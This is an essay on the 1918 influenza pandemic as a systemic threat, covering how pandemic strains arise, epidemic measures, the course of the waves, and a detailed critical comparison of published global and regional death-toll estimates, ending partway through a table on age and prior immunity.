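# Influenza Pandemics as a Threat to Governments, Trade and Social Order, with 1918 as the Reference Case

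## Influenza pandemics and the course of the 1918 outbreak

An influenza pandemic is the worldwide spread of an influenza A virus to which most people have little immunity. Four have occurred since 1900, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The first was by far the deadliest. Estimates of its death toll are still disputed and range from 17 to 100 million people, most of whom died within about four months in the autumn of 1918. It arrived in the last year of the First World War, when armies, merchant fleets and ministries were already stretched. For these reasons, it is the usual case for studying how a pandemic affects trade, government and public order as well as health.

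### How a new strain reaches people

Influenza viruses fall into four types, and only type A is known to have pandemic potential. It lives naturally in wild water birds, which makes eradication impossible, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Influenza (avian and other zoonotic)* (2026). Virologists divide type A into subtypes, such as H1N1, by two proteins on the surface of the virus, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N). The virus spreads from wild birds to poultry, pigs and other mammals, and occasionally to people, typically those who handle or slaughter infected animals or visit live bird markets. People infected this way usually don't pass the virus on, and none of the animal strains now in circulation, including H5N1 bird flu, has shown sustained spread from person to person.

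A pandemic needs a virus that is new to human immune systems and keeps spreading between people. Ordinary winter flu is not new enough, and a strain that people catch only from animals does not spread between them. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* (Saunders-Hastings and Krewski, 2016) traces the difference between seasonal and pandemic flu to two kinds of genetic change. In antigenic drift, which produces seasonal epidemics, small copying errors build up in the surface proteins, so immunity from earlier infections becomes less effective each year but not useless. In antigenic shift, which is much rarer, two different influenza viruses infect the same host and exchange genes, producing a virus that few people's immune systems have encountered. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 began this way, but the 1918 pandemic apparently did not. *1918 Influenza* (Taubenberger and Morens, 2006)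 concluded from the virus's genes that it entered the human population whole, from an unidentified bird-like source.

Immunity to a new strain is low at first because people have neither been infected with it nor vaccinated against it. Manufacturers cannot make a matched vaccine before the virus appears. Over the following years, survivors acquire immunity, the virus begins to drift, and it becomes a seasonal flu. Descendants of the 1918 strain circulated as seasonal flu for 38 years until the 1957 virus replaced them, according to *Influenza Milestones 1917*, a timeline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) puts the toll of seasonal flu at around 400,000 deaths a year, or 0.005 percent of the world's population.

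### Measuring an epidemic

Suppose a new strain reaches a town of 100,000 people and infects 40,000 of them over one winter. A quarter of the infected notice no symptoms. The other 30,000 fall ill, and 300 of them die. The attack rate, the share of the population that falls ill during an epidemic, is therefore 30 percent. Most of the sick stay at home, and doctors record only 10,000 cases.

The case fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of recognised cases, which here gives 3 percent. The infection fatality rate is the same number of deaths divided by all infections, including unnoticed ones, which gives 0.75 percent. Early in an outbreak, the recognised cases tend to be the severe ones, so the case fatality rate overstates the danger while mild cases go uncounted.

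Counts of influenza deaths in 1918 are unreliable because influenza was not a reportable disease when the pandemic began, and doctors often mistook it for something else. Researchers therefore use excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in the same period without the pandemic. If the town normally buries 1,500 people a year and buries 1,800 in the pandemic year, the excess is 300. The normal death rate they subtract is the reference rate, which is hard to choose because different years give different results. *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) illustrates this with an invented country that had 5,800 deaths per 100,000 people in 1918. The excess is 2,300 per 100,000 if the reference year is 1917, with 3,500 deaths per 100,000, and 1,300 if it is 1920, with 4,500.

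The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak can grow when R is above 1 and declines when it is below 1. Biggerstaff, Cauchemez and colleagues (2014), in *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, collected 51 published values for 1918 and found a median of 1.80, compared with 1.28 for seasonal flu. This difference compounds with each round of infection. If R is 1.80, ten infected travellers arriving in a town infect 18 people, who infect about 32 more. At three days a round, the tenth round comes after a month and produces some 3,600 new infections, compared with about 120 if R is 1.28.

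Growth slows as fewer people remain who can still catch the virus. In the simplest models, where everyone mixes with everyone, new infections start to fall once the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/R, which is 44 percent for an R of 1.80. Estimates of R vary more than the median suggests because they depend on an assumed interval between one infection and the next. One Canadian analysis of the autumn of 1918 gives an R of 2.4 if that interval is three days and 4.3 if it is six.

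### The course of 1918–1920

The first wave began in March 1918, and observers in the United States described it best. *A year of terror and a century of reflection* (Nickol and Kindrachuk, 2019) reports that 1,100 soldiers at Camp Funston, an army camp in Kansas, entered hospital within three weeks. Nearly 12 percent of American soldiers went into hospital with the illness between March and May. Troopships then carried it to Europe. Few of the sick died, and some doctors doubted that the disease was influenza because it seemed too mild and short.

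It is still not known whether the pandemic began in Kansas. Other proposed origins include a British base at Étaples in northern France, where a similar respiratory illness broke out in the winter of 1916–17, and northern China, from which the Allies brought labourers to Europe. Taubenberger and Morens judged the historical evidence too thin to identify the origin, and the virus's genes do not show where it emerged. The name "Spanish flu" is not evidence that it began in Spain. The warring countries suppressed news of the epidemic to protect morale, while newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely, so readers elsewhere concluded that it came from there.

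The second wave lasted from August until the end of December. Historians more or less agree that it started in the English naval harbour of Plymouth. One ship took it to Freetown in Sierra Leone, a port where vessels refuelled, and from there it spread along the African coast. New Zealand soldiers who had stopped at Freetown caught it, and more than 8,500 New Zealanders died within six weeks. Another ship carried it to Boston. In Philadelphia, influenza patients filled every bed in 31 hospitals. In India, which an earlier and milder wave had reached through Bombay, deaths peaked between September and November, as *A geographic analysis of population density thresholds in the influenza pandemic* recounts. The second wave struck the northern and southern hemispheres at the same time, which seasonal flu does not normally do.

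Most patients still recovered after about a week, but more developed pneumonia than in the spring, often from bacteria that followed the virus into the lungs, and doctors had no antibiotics. Healthy young adults died in unusually large numbers. Taubenberger and Morens estimate that about 500 million people, a third of humanity, fell ill during the pandemic and that more than 2.5 percent of cases were fatal. These figures do not fit well with the most quoted toll of 50 million deaths, which would mean that 10 percent of cases were fatal. Even the low estimate of 17.4 million deaths would mean 3.5 percent.

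A third wave followed in many countries early in 1919. Accounts of its severity differ, partly because severity varied so much by place. *Spatial dynamics of the 1918 influenza pandemic* describes the wave as weaker in American cities than in England and Wales. According to Johnson and Mueller (2002) in *Updating the Accounts*, a partly successful maritime quarantine kept the virus out of Australia until early 1919, and the country then had one long wave instead of three. Influenza returned to Scandinavia and some South Atlantic islands in 1920. Some historians count this as a fourth wave, though it may have been a separate epidemic with a changed strain.

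Nobody has fully explained why the waves came so close together. If infection leaves people immune, the spring wave should have left fewer people to infect in the autumn. *Prior immunity helps to explain wave-like behaviour of pandemic influenza in 1918-9* lists waning short-term immunity, drift of the virus, changes in social contact and the seasons as possible reasons. *Reinfections and Cross-Protection in the 1918/19 Influenza Pandemic*, a study based on a survey of factory workers, found that infection in the first wave gave some protection later, but reinfection grew more common from wave to wave. Governments could not judge from a mild first wave how severe the second would be, and the lull between them lasted weeks in some places and was barely noticeable in others.

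The First World War shaped much of the 1918 outbreak's course. Earlier pandemics had spread mainly along trade routes, but in 1918 mass troop movements brought together people who would otherwise never have met, and crowded them into trenches and camps with poor sanitation and too few doctors. The war also makes the pandemic's effects harder to identify, because it was already disrupting production, shipping and politics before the outbreak began.

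### Four pandemics compared

The death ranges below span the estimates in Nickol and Kindrachuk, Our World in Data, *Global Mortality Impact of the 1957-1959 Influenza Pandemic* and *Pandemic Influenza (Human)*, a hazard profile from the UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR). The shares for the three later pandemics assume world populations of about 2.9, 3.5 and 6.8 billion. The reproduction numbers are the medians from Biggerstaff and colleagues.

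| Pandemic | Deaths (millions) | Share of world population | Median R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1920 (H1N1) | 17–100 | 0.95–5.4% | 1.80 |
| 1957–1959 (H2N2) | 0.7–4 | 0.02–0.14% | 1.65 |
| 1968–1970 (H3N2) | 0.5–4 | 0.01–0.11% | 1.80 |
| 2009–2010 (H1N1) | 0.1–1.9 | 0.001–0.03% | 1.46 |
| Ordinary flu year | about 0.4 | 0.005% | 1.28 |

The 1968 virus spread about as readily as the 1918 virus but killed a far smaller share of the world's population. The 1918 virus was exceptional in how often infection ended in death, partly because doctors did not yet have the antibiotics against bacterial pneumonia that were available by 1957. The 2009 pandemic may have killed fewer people than an ordinary flu year, but it spread quickly. By June, two months after the first reports from North America, 74 countries and territories had confirmed infections, according to WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1)*.

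A "1918-scale pandemic" kills about the same share of the world's population as the 1918 pandemic did, roughly 1 to 3 percent. The lower end corresponds to Spreeuwenberg and colleagues' estimate of 17.4 million deaths, and the upper end to Johnson and Mueller's estimate of 50 million. In a world of eight billion people, that share would be 80 to 240 million deaths. Of the four pandemics, only the one in 1918 killed anywhere near this share.

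### What would make a pandemic a systemic threat

A systemic threat is a shock that strikes many connected systems at once, so that the failure of one weakens the others. A very large death toll is a catastrophe, but it does not necessarily have this effect. For influenza, the proposed chain runs from infection to absence and death, then to lost output, interrupted trade, strained government and finally public disorder, though any step can fail to cause the next. UNDRR describes the first part of this chain, in which pandemics strain health care and other essential services, may cause significant economic losses, and may call for a sustained response in energy and food production.

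Influenza keeps few people from work if the illness is mild, as in the spring of 1918, or if it mainly strikes people who are not employed. Even a severe strain may take away only a small share of a year's labour. Suppose the town of 100,000 has 50,000 workers, of whom 30 percent fall ill and miss five working days each. That is 75,000 days lost out of 12.5 million in a year of 250 working days, or 0.6 percent. If all the absences fall within an eight-week outbreak, the average over those weeks is just under 4 percent, with a higher peak. Deaths remove workers permanently, but at 1918 rates they remove at most a few in every hundred.

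For output to fall much further, something else has to keep people away. This could be avoidance behaviour, where people stay away from work, shops and travel for fear of infection, or public-health measures such as closures, bans on gatherings and quarantine. Absence can also do disproportionate damage where a power station or port depends on a few specialists. On the other hand, colleagues cover for the sick, and a factory can often make up lost production the following month. Saunders-Hastings and Krewski report that absenteeism in 1918 shut schools and businesses, many of which went bankrupt, but this does not show how much national output fell.

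Lost output interrupts trade only if buyers run out of stocks and cannot find another supplier. When outbreaks peak in different months in different places, one region can supply another. Regions were much less able to do this in the autumn of 1918, because the wave struck both hemispheres at the same time. However, a local outbreak usually lasts six to ten weeks, and a warehouse may hold enough stock to last that long.

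A pandemic strains governments by reducing revenue, increasing demands on them, and making soldiers, police and officials ill. Governments can borrow, postpone other business or call on volunteers, and a state already mobilised for war has unusual powers to do so but unusually little to spare. The last link, from a strained government to disorder in the streets, is the least automatic. Hunger, unpaid wages or a loss of trust could bring crowds out, but fear of infection could equally keep people at home, and neighbours who nurse each other may make up for some of what the state fails to do.

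## How many people died in 1918–1920

Published estimates of the pandemic's death toll range from 17.4 million to 100 million, and Western Europe and North America account for hardly any of the difference. By Johnson and Mueller's 2002 count, North America, Oceania and Europe outside Russia together lost fewer than 3 million people. Most of the other victims lived in Asia, Africa and Russia, where death registration was patchy, broke down during the pandemic or did not exist. A world total therefore depends mainly on how its author estimated the unrecorded deaths.

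### Counting deaths without good records

The most direct method is to add up the death certificates that name influenza. This misses victims who were not seen by a doctor or whose doctor did not recognise the disease, and many certificates gave pneumonia or another cause instead. For Britain, Johnson and Mueller therefore counted the excess deaths from five causes combined (influenza, pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis and heart disease) from June 1918 to May 1919. They estimated about 200,000 deaths in England and Wales. An earlier worldwide tally had given 112,239 for the same area.

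*The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* reports that deaths from respiratory disease measure the pandemic's toll more precisely than deaths from all causes. That is probably right for a city with doctors, but the method would fail in India. According to Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, people with little medical knowledge often reported village deaths there, and most influenza deaths were recorded as "fevers", along with malaria. Recorded respiratory deaths hardly rose in India in 1918, so counting only those would miss almost all of the pandemic's deaths.

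Excess mortality from all causes avoids the problem of diagnosis, but the result depends on which years serve as the reference. On Java, the most populous island of the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), officials registered 1,227,121 deaths in 1918 and 930,095 in 1919, according to figures quoted by Chandra in *Mortality from the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 in Indonesia*. Deaths averaged 710,042 a year in 1916, 1917, 1920 and 1921, which gives an excess of about 737,000 for the two pandemic years. The excess is 897,000 if only 1916 and 1917 are used as the reference, and 578,000 if only 1920 and 1921 are used.

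Deaths from war, famine or malaria in the same months are also counted as influenza deaths, which raises the estimate, while unregistered deaths are missing, which lowers it. Registration tends to fail where the most people are dying, so the undercount is probably largest in the worst-hit places.

Where death registers are poor but censuses are decent, demographers can calculate population loss instead. They fit a growth trend to the censuses before the pandemic, project it forward to 1918, and compare the result with the population that later censuses imply. Chandra did this for 15 districts of Java, using the logarithm of population and allowing for a break in 1918. The break was −0.14, so population fell about 13 percent below its trend. The loss was 4.26 to 4.37 million people, almost six times the excess deaths recorded in the registers.

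Fewer births account for some of those missing people. *Birth Patterns in the Aftermath of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in India* reports that births fell sharply in the United States, Japan and Taiwan nine to ten months after the October peak. Missing births cannot be separated from deaths in census totals, so Chandra treats the Java figure as an upper limit on deaths.

The assumed growth rate matters even more. Suppose a district had 10 million people 13 years before the pandemic. By 1918 it would have 12.5 million at a growth rate of 1.75 percent a year, but 11.5 million at 1.1 percent. A demographer who wrongly uses the higher rate adds a million people who never existed to the death toll. Van der Eng (2023), in *Mortality from the influenza pandemic of 1918-19 in Indonesia*, argues that this error inflated the estimate for Java. With growth of 1.1 percent instead of 1.75, the loss falls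 to 1.47 million.

A similar doubt applies to Japan. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (2013), Chandra calculated a population loss of about 2 million, whereas estimates from vital records range from 257,000 to 481,000 deaths. Chandra attributes the gap to faulty records, but they would have had to miss at least three of every four influenza deaths. After the correction for Java, an overestimated population growth trend seems a more likely explanation.

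### Adding up the world country by country

Most world totals come from adding up national ones. The earliest, in Edwin Jordan's *Epidemic Influenza* (1927), was 21.6 million deaths. Jordan had data from North America, Europe and a few large British colonies (Athukorala and Athukorala, *The Great Influenza Pandemic of 1918–20*, 2020). Johnson and Mueller call his total "almost ludicrously low" because later research attributed about 18 million deaths to India alone. In 1991 David Patterson and Gerald Pyle combined studies of 44 countries and estimated 24.7 to 39.3 million deaths, preferring a figure of 30 million. China had no central death statistics, so they guessed its toll from death rates in neighbouring countries.

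Johnson and Mueller extended the list to 57 countries after a 1998 conference in Cape Town brought together new regional studies. Some of their figures covered only certain cities, some only the autumn wave, and some only deaths that doctors had certified as influenza. Where records covered only part of a population, researchers often applied that part's death rate to the whole country. Johnson and Mueller also asked other historians of the pandemic for their opinion of the figures.

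Johnson and Mueller's continental totals are 26 to 36 million deaths in Asia, 2.4 million in Africa, 2.3 million in Europe, 1.5 million in the Americas and 0.1 million in Oceania. These add up to 32 to 42 million, but the paper gives a global total of more than 48.8 million, which it rounds to 50 million, without showing where the extra deaths occurred. The figure of 100 million is double that, because the true toll might be "as much as 100 percent understated". Almost every re-examination of a country had raised its total, which gave Johnson and Mueller a reason to expect some undercounting but no way to calculate how much.

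Some of the entries are hard to believe. Cameroon is listed with 250,000 deaths in a population of 561,000, or 45 percent. That is about twice the rate in Western Samoa, usually described as the worst-hit country. Russia is listed with 450,000 deaths among 184 million people, a lower rate than Denmark's, even though Russia was in the middle of a revolution.

Athukorala and Athukorala later updated the list to 72 countries with 94 percent of the world's population. They assumed the average death rate for the remaining 6 percent, which gave 34.5 to 43.9 million deaths, and rejected 100 million as "well off the mark". The figure of 50 million is still used despite such revisions. Even the summary of their later book, *The 1918–20 Influenza Pandemic* (Athukorala and Athukorala, 2022), puts the toll at over fifty million.

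*The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that 40 million people died worldwide, based on data from 48 countries with 92 percent of the world's population. It uses annual counts of deaths from influenza and related illnesses where these existed. For some other countries, it uses all deaths above the average of the three years before and the three years after 1918–1920. The total for the 48 countries was 36.9 million deaths, including 16.7 million in India and 8.1 million in China. Scaling up to the whole world added about 3 million.

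Much of the data in Barro and colleagues depends on Johnson and Mueller's national figures, so it does not independently support them. Barro and colleagues list Johnson and Mueller among their main sources, and their death rates for Kenya, Guatemala, Indonesia, Madagascar and Nigeria match Johnson and Mueller's to the last digit. Their rate for China, 1.43 percent, is the midpoint of Johnson and Mueller's range of 0.84 to 2.01 percent. They apply this guessed rate to a population of 570 million instead of 472 million, which gives 8.1 million deaths instead of 6.7 million. Their rate for Russia does differ. It is 1.87 percent, which on Johnson and Mueller's population figure would mean 3.4 million deaths instead of Johnson and Mueller's 450,000.

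### The argument for 17.4 million

In 2018, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues calculated an average excess death rate for a sample of countries and multiplied it by the world's population, rather than adding up deaths country by country. Data for thirteen of the countries, mostly in Western Europe and with 159 million people in total, came from the Human Mortality Database, an archive of national population statistics. The fourteenth was British India, with 243 million. The whole sample covered 402 million people, about a fifth of the world's population.

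For each country and each of ten age groups, the researchers compared the pandemic years with the two years before and the two years after. The high scenario uses the reference year with the lowest death rate, which gives the largest excess. The low scenario uses the one with the rate closest to the pandemic year's, and the medium scenario uses the average of all four. The researchers then used a statistical model to correct for the long-term trend in mortality and for the war in Finland, Italy, France, England and Wales, and Scotland.

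| Estimated deaths (millions) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918, uncorrected | 17.3 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| 1918, corrected for trend | 16.7 | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| 1918, corrected for trend and war | 15.3 | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| 1919, corrected for trend and war | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

The low scenario gives a higher estimate than the medium one, probably because it ignores reference years with more deaths than the pandemic year, while the medium scenario includes them in its average. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues preferred these two scenarios because they show fewer excess deaths among small children and the old, which fits what is known of the 1918 virus. Averaging the two gives 14.9 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, a total of 17.4 million. The high scenario gives 23.8 million, so the choice of reference year affects the total far more than the correction for war, which removes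 just over a million deaths.

Spreeuwenberg and colleagues also argue that any total above 25 million is unrealistic. Corrected death rates were similar in most of their sample, and only India's was far higher. A global toll above 25 million would require many countries outside the sample to resemble India, and the researchers doubt that influenza caused all of India's excess deaths. They suspect that famine and other diseases contributed. India's relative mortality was highest among children under 15, the group in which the other countries had their lowest. Its deaths were also above normal in every month of 1918 and 1919, including months without a major wave. From January to August 1918, the excess averaged 77 per 100,000 people a month. As a further test, the researchers added hypothetical pandemic tolls to the world's death rate in a normal year. With a toll of 100 million, India's death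 rate would have been below the world average.

A toll of 100 million would be 5.3 percent of a world population of 1.9 billion, a rate that only a few small or exceptionally hard-hit places are known to have reached. This is a strong argument against that figure. The argument against 25 million is much weaker, because it assumes that the sample average represents the world.

### India's weight in the average

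The average excess for 1918 is 487 deaths per 100,000 people without India and 787.5 with it. India must have had about the same weight in this average as any other country. If it counted as one country among 14, its own rate was 14 × 787.5 − 13 × 487, or about 4,700 per 100,000. If it counted by population, as 60 percent of the sample, its rate was only about 980. No serious estimate for India is that low, and some of its western provinces lost more than 4,000 per 100,000. Iceland, with fewer than a million people, therefore counted for as much as British India, with 243 million.

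A rate of 4,700 per 100,000 means 11.4 million deaths in British India in 1918, and the same calculation for 1919 adds 1.2 million. If the world total was 17.4 million, only 4.8 million of the other 1.65 billion people died. That is a death rate of 0.29 percent, half the rate in the 13 mostly European countries. Applying the rate from those 13 countries to everyone outside British India would raise the world total to 22.3 million. Barro and colleagues' rates for Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa are three to six times higher than the rate in the 13 countries.

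A larger Indian toll makes the global estimate of 17.4 million even harder to reconcile with other counts. If India lost 14 million people, only 3.4 million deaths remain for everywhere else, but Johnson and Mueller count 3.8 million in Europe and the Americas alone. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues suggest that readers who distrust the Indian data should use their estimate without India, which is 11.2 million for the whole world and so lower than the toll their own data imply for British India.

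Weighting the sample by population would not solve the problem, because India would then stand for 60 percent of humanity and the estimate would exceed 60 million deaths. The sample is too small and too European for any single average of it to represent the world. In Barro and colleagues' wider sample of 48 countries, the plain average death rate is 1.42 percent and the average weighted by population is 2.10 percent. Applied to 1.9 billion people, the first gives 27 million deaths and the second 40 million. The mean excess death rate of 1.06 percent across 27 countries, which NEJM Clinician reports from a 2006 study by Christopher Murray and colleagues, needs the same caution. It would give about 20 million deaths, but only if it matched the rate for the world's population as a whole.

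Chandra and Christensen's letter to the journal about the estimate, *RE* (2019), drew a reply under the same title from Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2019). The reply examines how death rates were distributed across countries and uses knowledge of other influenza pandemics to judge how much they should vary. But later pandemics are an uncertain guide to 1918. Even within New Zealand, Johnson and Mueller's figures show a death rate of 4.2 percent among Māori and 0.6 percent among everyone else.

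### The dispute over India

India had more deaths than any other country by almost every estimate, so the world total depends largely on the figure for India. Tumbe lists estimates by White, Marten, Davis, Mills and Hill, and adds a new one.

| Estimate | Area | Method | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (1919) | British-ruled districts | Registered deaths to 30 November 1918 | 5 |
| Marten (1923) | British-ruled districts | Excess mortality | 8.5 |
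| Marten (1923) | Subcontinent | Population loss | 12–13 |
| Davis (1951) | Subcontinent | Excess mortality, corrected for unregistered deaths | 18.5 |
| Davis (1951) | Subcontinent | Population loss | 22.6 |
| Mills (1986) | Subcontinent | Excess mortality | 10 |
| Mills (1986) | Subcontinent | The same, corrected for unregistered deaths | 17 |
| Hill (2011) | British-ruled districts | Excess mortality | 13.3 |
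| Hill (2011) | Subcontinent | Population loss | 17.8 |
| Barro and colleagues | Subcontinent | Excess mortality | 16.7 |
| Tumbe | Subcontinent | Population loss | 20–30 |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from how they treat unregistered deaths. Mills raised the figure from 10 to 17 million by assuming that the registers had recorded only 10 of every 17 deaths. Tumbe's main objection to Spreeuwenberg and colleagues is that they relied on registers that the pandemic had overwhelmed. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues call underestimation "highly unlikely" because they used deaths from all causes, but that protects only against wrong diagnoses, since unreported deaths are missing from the total whatever their cause.

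Estimates also disagree about the princely states, which Indian rulers governed under British supremacy. These states had at least a fifth of the population, but the death registers usually left them out. If their people died at the same rate as everyone else, multiplying the British-ruled total by 1.33 would give the total for the subcontinent. Tumbe reran an earlier population-loss model with 566 districts instead of 199, raising its coverage from 75 to 96 percent of the population. He estimated a loss of 17.5 million people in the British-ruled districts and 30 million in the whole subcontinent, a ratio of 1.7. If so, the princely states lost people at more than twice the rate of the British-ruled districts. Census figures give this some support, since between 1911 and 1921 the population fell by about 7 percent in the princely state of Hyderabad and in the states of Rajputana, and by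 less than 2 percent in British-ruled Bombay.

The total of 30 million is less convincing than the ratio. It depends on population growth of 0.84 percent a year before 1918, compared with 0.50 percent in the earlier model. Tumbe uses censuses from 1901 onward, just after two famines, so the trend may include a temporary recovery. Starting with the 1901 census instead of the 1891 census raised the earlier model's estimate from 13.9 million deaths to 15.5 million. Hill also found that missing births could account for a large part of the apparent loss. Tumbe therefore treats 30 million as an upper limit and settles on more than 20 million.

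Some of the Indian dead were victims of hunger as well as influenza. The drought of 1918 was one of the three worst on record, and food prices rose steeply. Over a full year, the monthly excess deaths that Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found before September would have come to 2.2 million in British India. But influenza caused some of those deaths too, because the first wave had reached India by May or June. It is also hard to classify the death of a half-starved person who caught influenza. Most of the evidence fits a toll of 13 to 20 million, and several estimates by different methods lie between 16 and 19 million.

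### Indonesia, China and Africa

For a long time, the most quoted figure for Indonesia was 1.5 million deaths. It comes from a 1987 study by Colin Brown, who gave no source for it. Patterson and Pyle adopted it, as did Johnson and Mueller. After the correction for Java's growth rate, van der Eng estimates about 2 million deaths for the whole colony. The figure of more than 4 million for Java alone no longer looks tenable.

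China's death toll greatly affects the world total, but it is poorly known. Johnson and Mueller estimate 4 to 9.5 million deaths. Wataru Iijima, using records from Chinese treaty ports, Hong Kong, Taiwan and a Japanese-leased territory, estimated 1 to 1.28 million. Johnson and Mueller were not persuaded, arguing that a lack of records does not mean a lack of illness. However, Athukorala and Athukorala cite newspapers, city records and reports by foreign missionaries that describe the disease as widespread but mild. Port records may not reflect conditions in the interior, where most Chinese lived, so neither estimate can be excluded. The upper ends of the two ranges differ by about 8 million deaths, more than twice what Johnson and Mueller count for Europe and the Americas together.

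Estimates of Africa's death toll rely on data from a few colonies, most of them British. Athukorala and Athukorala found no data for any Portuguese colony or for most of the French ones. Even where records exist, they conflict. Johnson and Mueller's figures give Kenya a death rate of 5.8 percent, but *Impact of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Coastal Kenya* found 4,593 reported deaths among 181,199 people in five districts, or 2.5 percent. The coast may have had a lower death rate than the rest of Kenya, or its officials may have missed about half the deaths.

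The death toll in the Middle East is just as uncertain. Johnson and Mueller estimate at most 430,000 deaths for south-west Asia. Athukorala and Athukorala's share for the Middle East implies about 1.9 million, with a death rate of 14.5 percent in Iran.

### Infections, fatality and the 50 million

Taubenberger and Morens estimate that there were 500 million cases and that about 2.5 percent were fatal. That gives 12.5 million deaths, which is inconsistent with a toll of 50 million. Athukorala and Athukorala's survey has the same problem. They report that 32 percent of the world fell ill and that 2.5 percent of those people died, which comes to about 15 million deaths, but they also give a total of around 40 million.

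Barro and colleagues traced the infection figure to its source. Taubenberger and Morens relied on two older works, one of which took its numbers mainly from the other, a 1920 article by Wade Frost. Frost used a US Public Health Service survey that asked 130,000 people to report from memory whether they had had influenza. Overall, 29.3 percent said yes, with local shares ranging from 18.5 percent in New London, Connecticut, to 53.5 percent in San Antonio, Texas. Frost warned that the survey was weak evidence even for the United States as a whole. It also counted illness, so it missed people who caught the virus without noticing.

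The 2.5 percent fatality rate is the figure most clearly wrong for the world. Athukorala and Athukorala list case fatality rates of 0.7 percent in Australia, 1.2 percent in New Zealand and Japan, and 1.6 percent in the United States, but 7.4 to 11.8 percent in India. India had many cases, so its rate counts heavily in a world average. If a third of humanity fell ill, 40 million deaths would mean about 6 percent of the sick died. Barro and colleagues call that rate speculative because the number of sick people outside the United States is little more than a guess. Deaths as a share of the whole population are a safer measure.

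### The range the evidence allows

Adding the lowest and the highest defensible figures for each region gives a rough range for the world.

| Region | Low (millions) | High (millions) | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 13 | 20 | Unregistered deaths, princely states |
| China | 1 | 9.5 | No national records |
| Indonesia | 1.5 | 2 | Java's growth rate, outer islands |
| Rest of Asia, with the Middle East | 1.4 | 4.1 | Iran and its neighbours |
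| Africa | 2.4 | 2.4 | Only one full tally |
| Europe, with Russia | 2.3 | 5.3 | Russia |
| Americas and Oceania | 1.6 | 1.6 | Small differences only |
| World | 23 | 45 | |

The African figure could easily be wrong by a million in either direction, but that would not change the world total much. That total is 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the 1.9 billion people then alive. Both ends of the range are unlikely because they require every doubtful case to be resolved in the same direction, which a toll between 30 and 40 million does not. The estimate of 17.4 million is too low unless most of Asia and Africa fared better than Western Europe. A toll of 50 million would require about 5 million more deaths than the high figures for all regions combined, and nobody has shown where 100 million people could have died.

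## Who died in 1918, and why some places lost far more

Influenza normally kills infants and old people, so a graph of its death rate by age looks like a U. In 1918, a third peak between the ages of 20 and 40 made the graph look like a W. Taubenberger and Morens, whose curves come from American records, report that people aged 15 to 34 died of influenza and pneumonia at more than 20 times the rate of earlier years. Nearly half of the pandemic's victims were between 20 and 40. People under 65 accounted for more than 99 percent of the excess deaths, compared with 36 percent in 1957 and 48 percent in 1968. *Age-Specific Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Gagnon, Miller and colleagues, 2013) places the peak at exactly 28 years in Canadian and American records. The pandemic therefore killed more workers and parents of small children than people near the end of their lives.

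Infants, young adults and the old died more often in 1918 mainly because their influenza more often turned into pneumonia. Once pneumonia had set in, it was about as deadly as usual. A higher infection rate does not explain why more young adults died, since children aged 5 to 15 had the highest attack rates and the lowest death rates, according to Morens, Taubenberger and Fauci (2008), in *Predominant Role of Bacterial Pneumonia as a Cause of Death*.

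### How influenza killed

Most victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza, though some accounts from 1918 suggest that the virus killed people directly and within hours. An army doctor at Camp Devens in Massachusetts, quoted in *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, described soldiers who turned blue soon after reaching hospital and then suffocated, about 100 a day. Brundage and Shanks (2008), in *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, concluded from the medical literature of the time that such rapid deaths were alarming but uncommon.

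Morens and colleagues re-examined lung tissue from 58 people who had died at American military bases and found severe bacterial pneumonia in virtually all of them. They also collected the results of 8,398 autopsies from 15 countries. In the 68 most carefully reported series, 92.7 percent of lung samples grew bacteria, mostly pneumococci, streptococci and staphylococci, which commonly live in the nose and throat. The virus destroyed the lining of the airways, which normally keeps such bacteria out of the lungs. This damage had often begun to heal even in patients who died, so many of them might have recovered if bacteria had not invaded.

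Bacteria can also multiply in a body after death, so a positive sample alone proves little. The 58 lungs are better evidence because white blood cells had massed around the infection, which happens only in a living patient. *Time from Illness Onset to Death, 1918 Influenza and Pneumococcal Pneumonia* (Klugman, Astley and Lipsitch, 2009) found that the timing of deaths was also consistent with bacterial pneumonia. Soldiers died a median of 10 days after falling ill, about as long as pneumococcal pneumonia takes to kill. But autopsies require hospitals and pathologists, so they may not reflect how villagers in India died.

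If bacteria caused most of the deaths, antibiotics should prevent many of them in a similar pandemic. In animal experiments during the 1940s, antibiotics given early reduced or removed the extra danger of being infected with both influenza and bacteria. But most people who died in the 1957 pandemic also had bacterial pneumonia, even though doctors had antibiotics by then. Suppose 100 people would die without treatment, 90 of them from bacterial pneumonia, and antibiotics save half of the patients who receive them. If all 90 receive them, 55 people still die. If supplies run short and only a third of the 90 do, 85 die. Resistant bacteria would raise the toll further. Morens and colleagues also caution that a pandemic caused by a descendant of H5N1 bird flu might not follow the same course.

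### Why young adults died

*Genesis and pathogenesis of the 1918 pandemic H1N1 influenza A virus* (Worobey, Han and Rambaut, 2014) offers the most developed explanation of the peak in deaths among young adults. It proposes that the first influenza virus a person catches as a child shapes their immunity for life. By its reconstruction, the 1889 pandemic virus differed from the 1918 virus in both surface proteins, so people born around 1889 had the least useful immunity of any adults.

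| Born about | Age in 1918 | Proposed first virus | Proteins shared with the 1918 virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 88 | H1N1 | Both |
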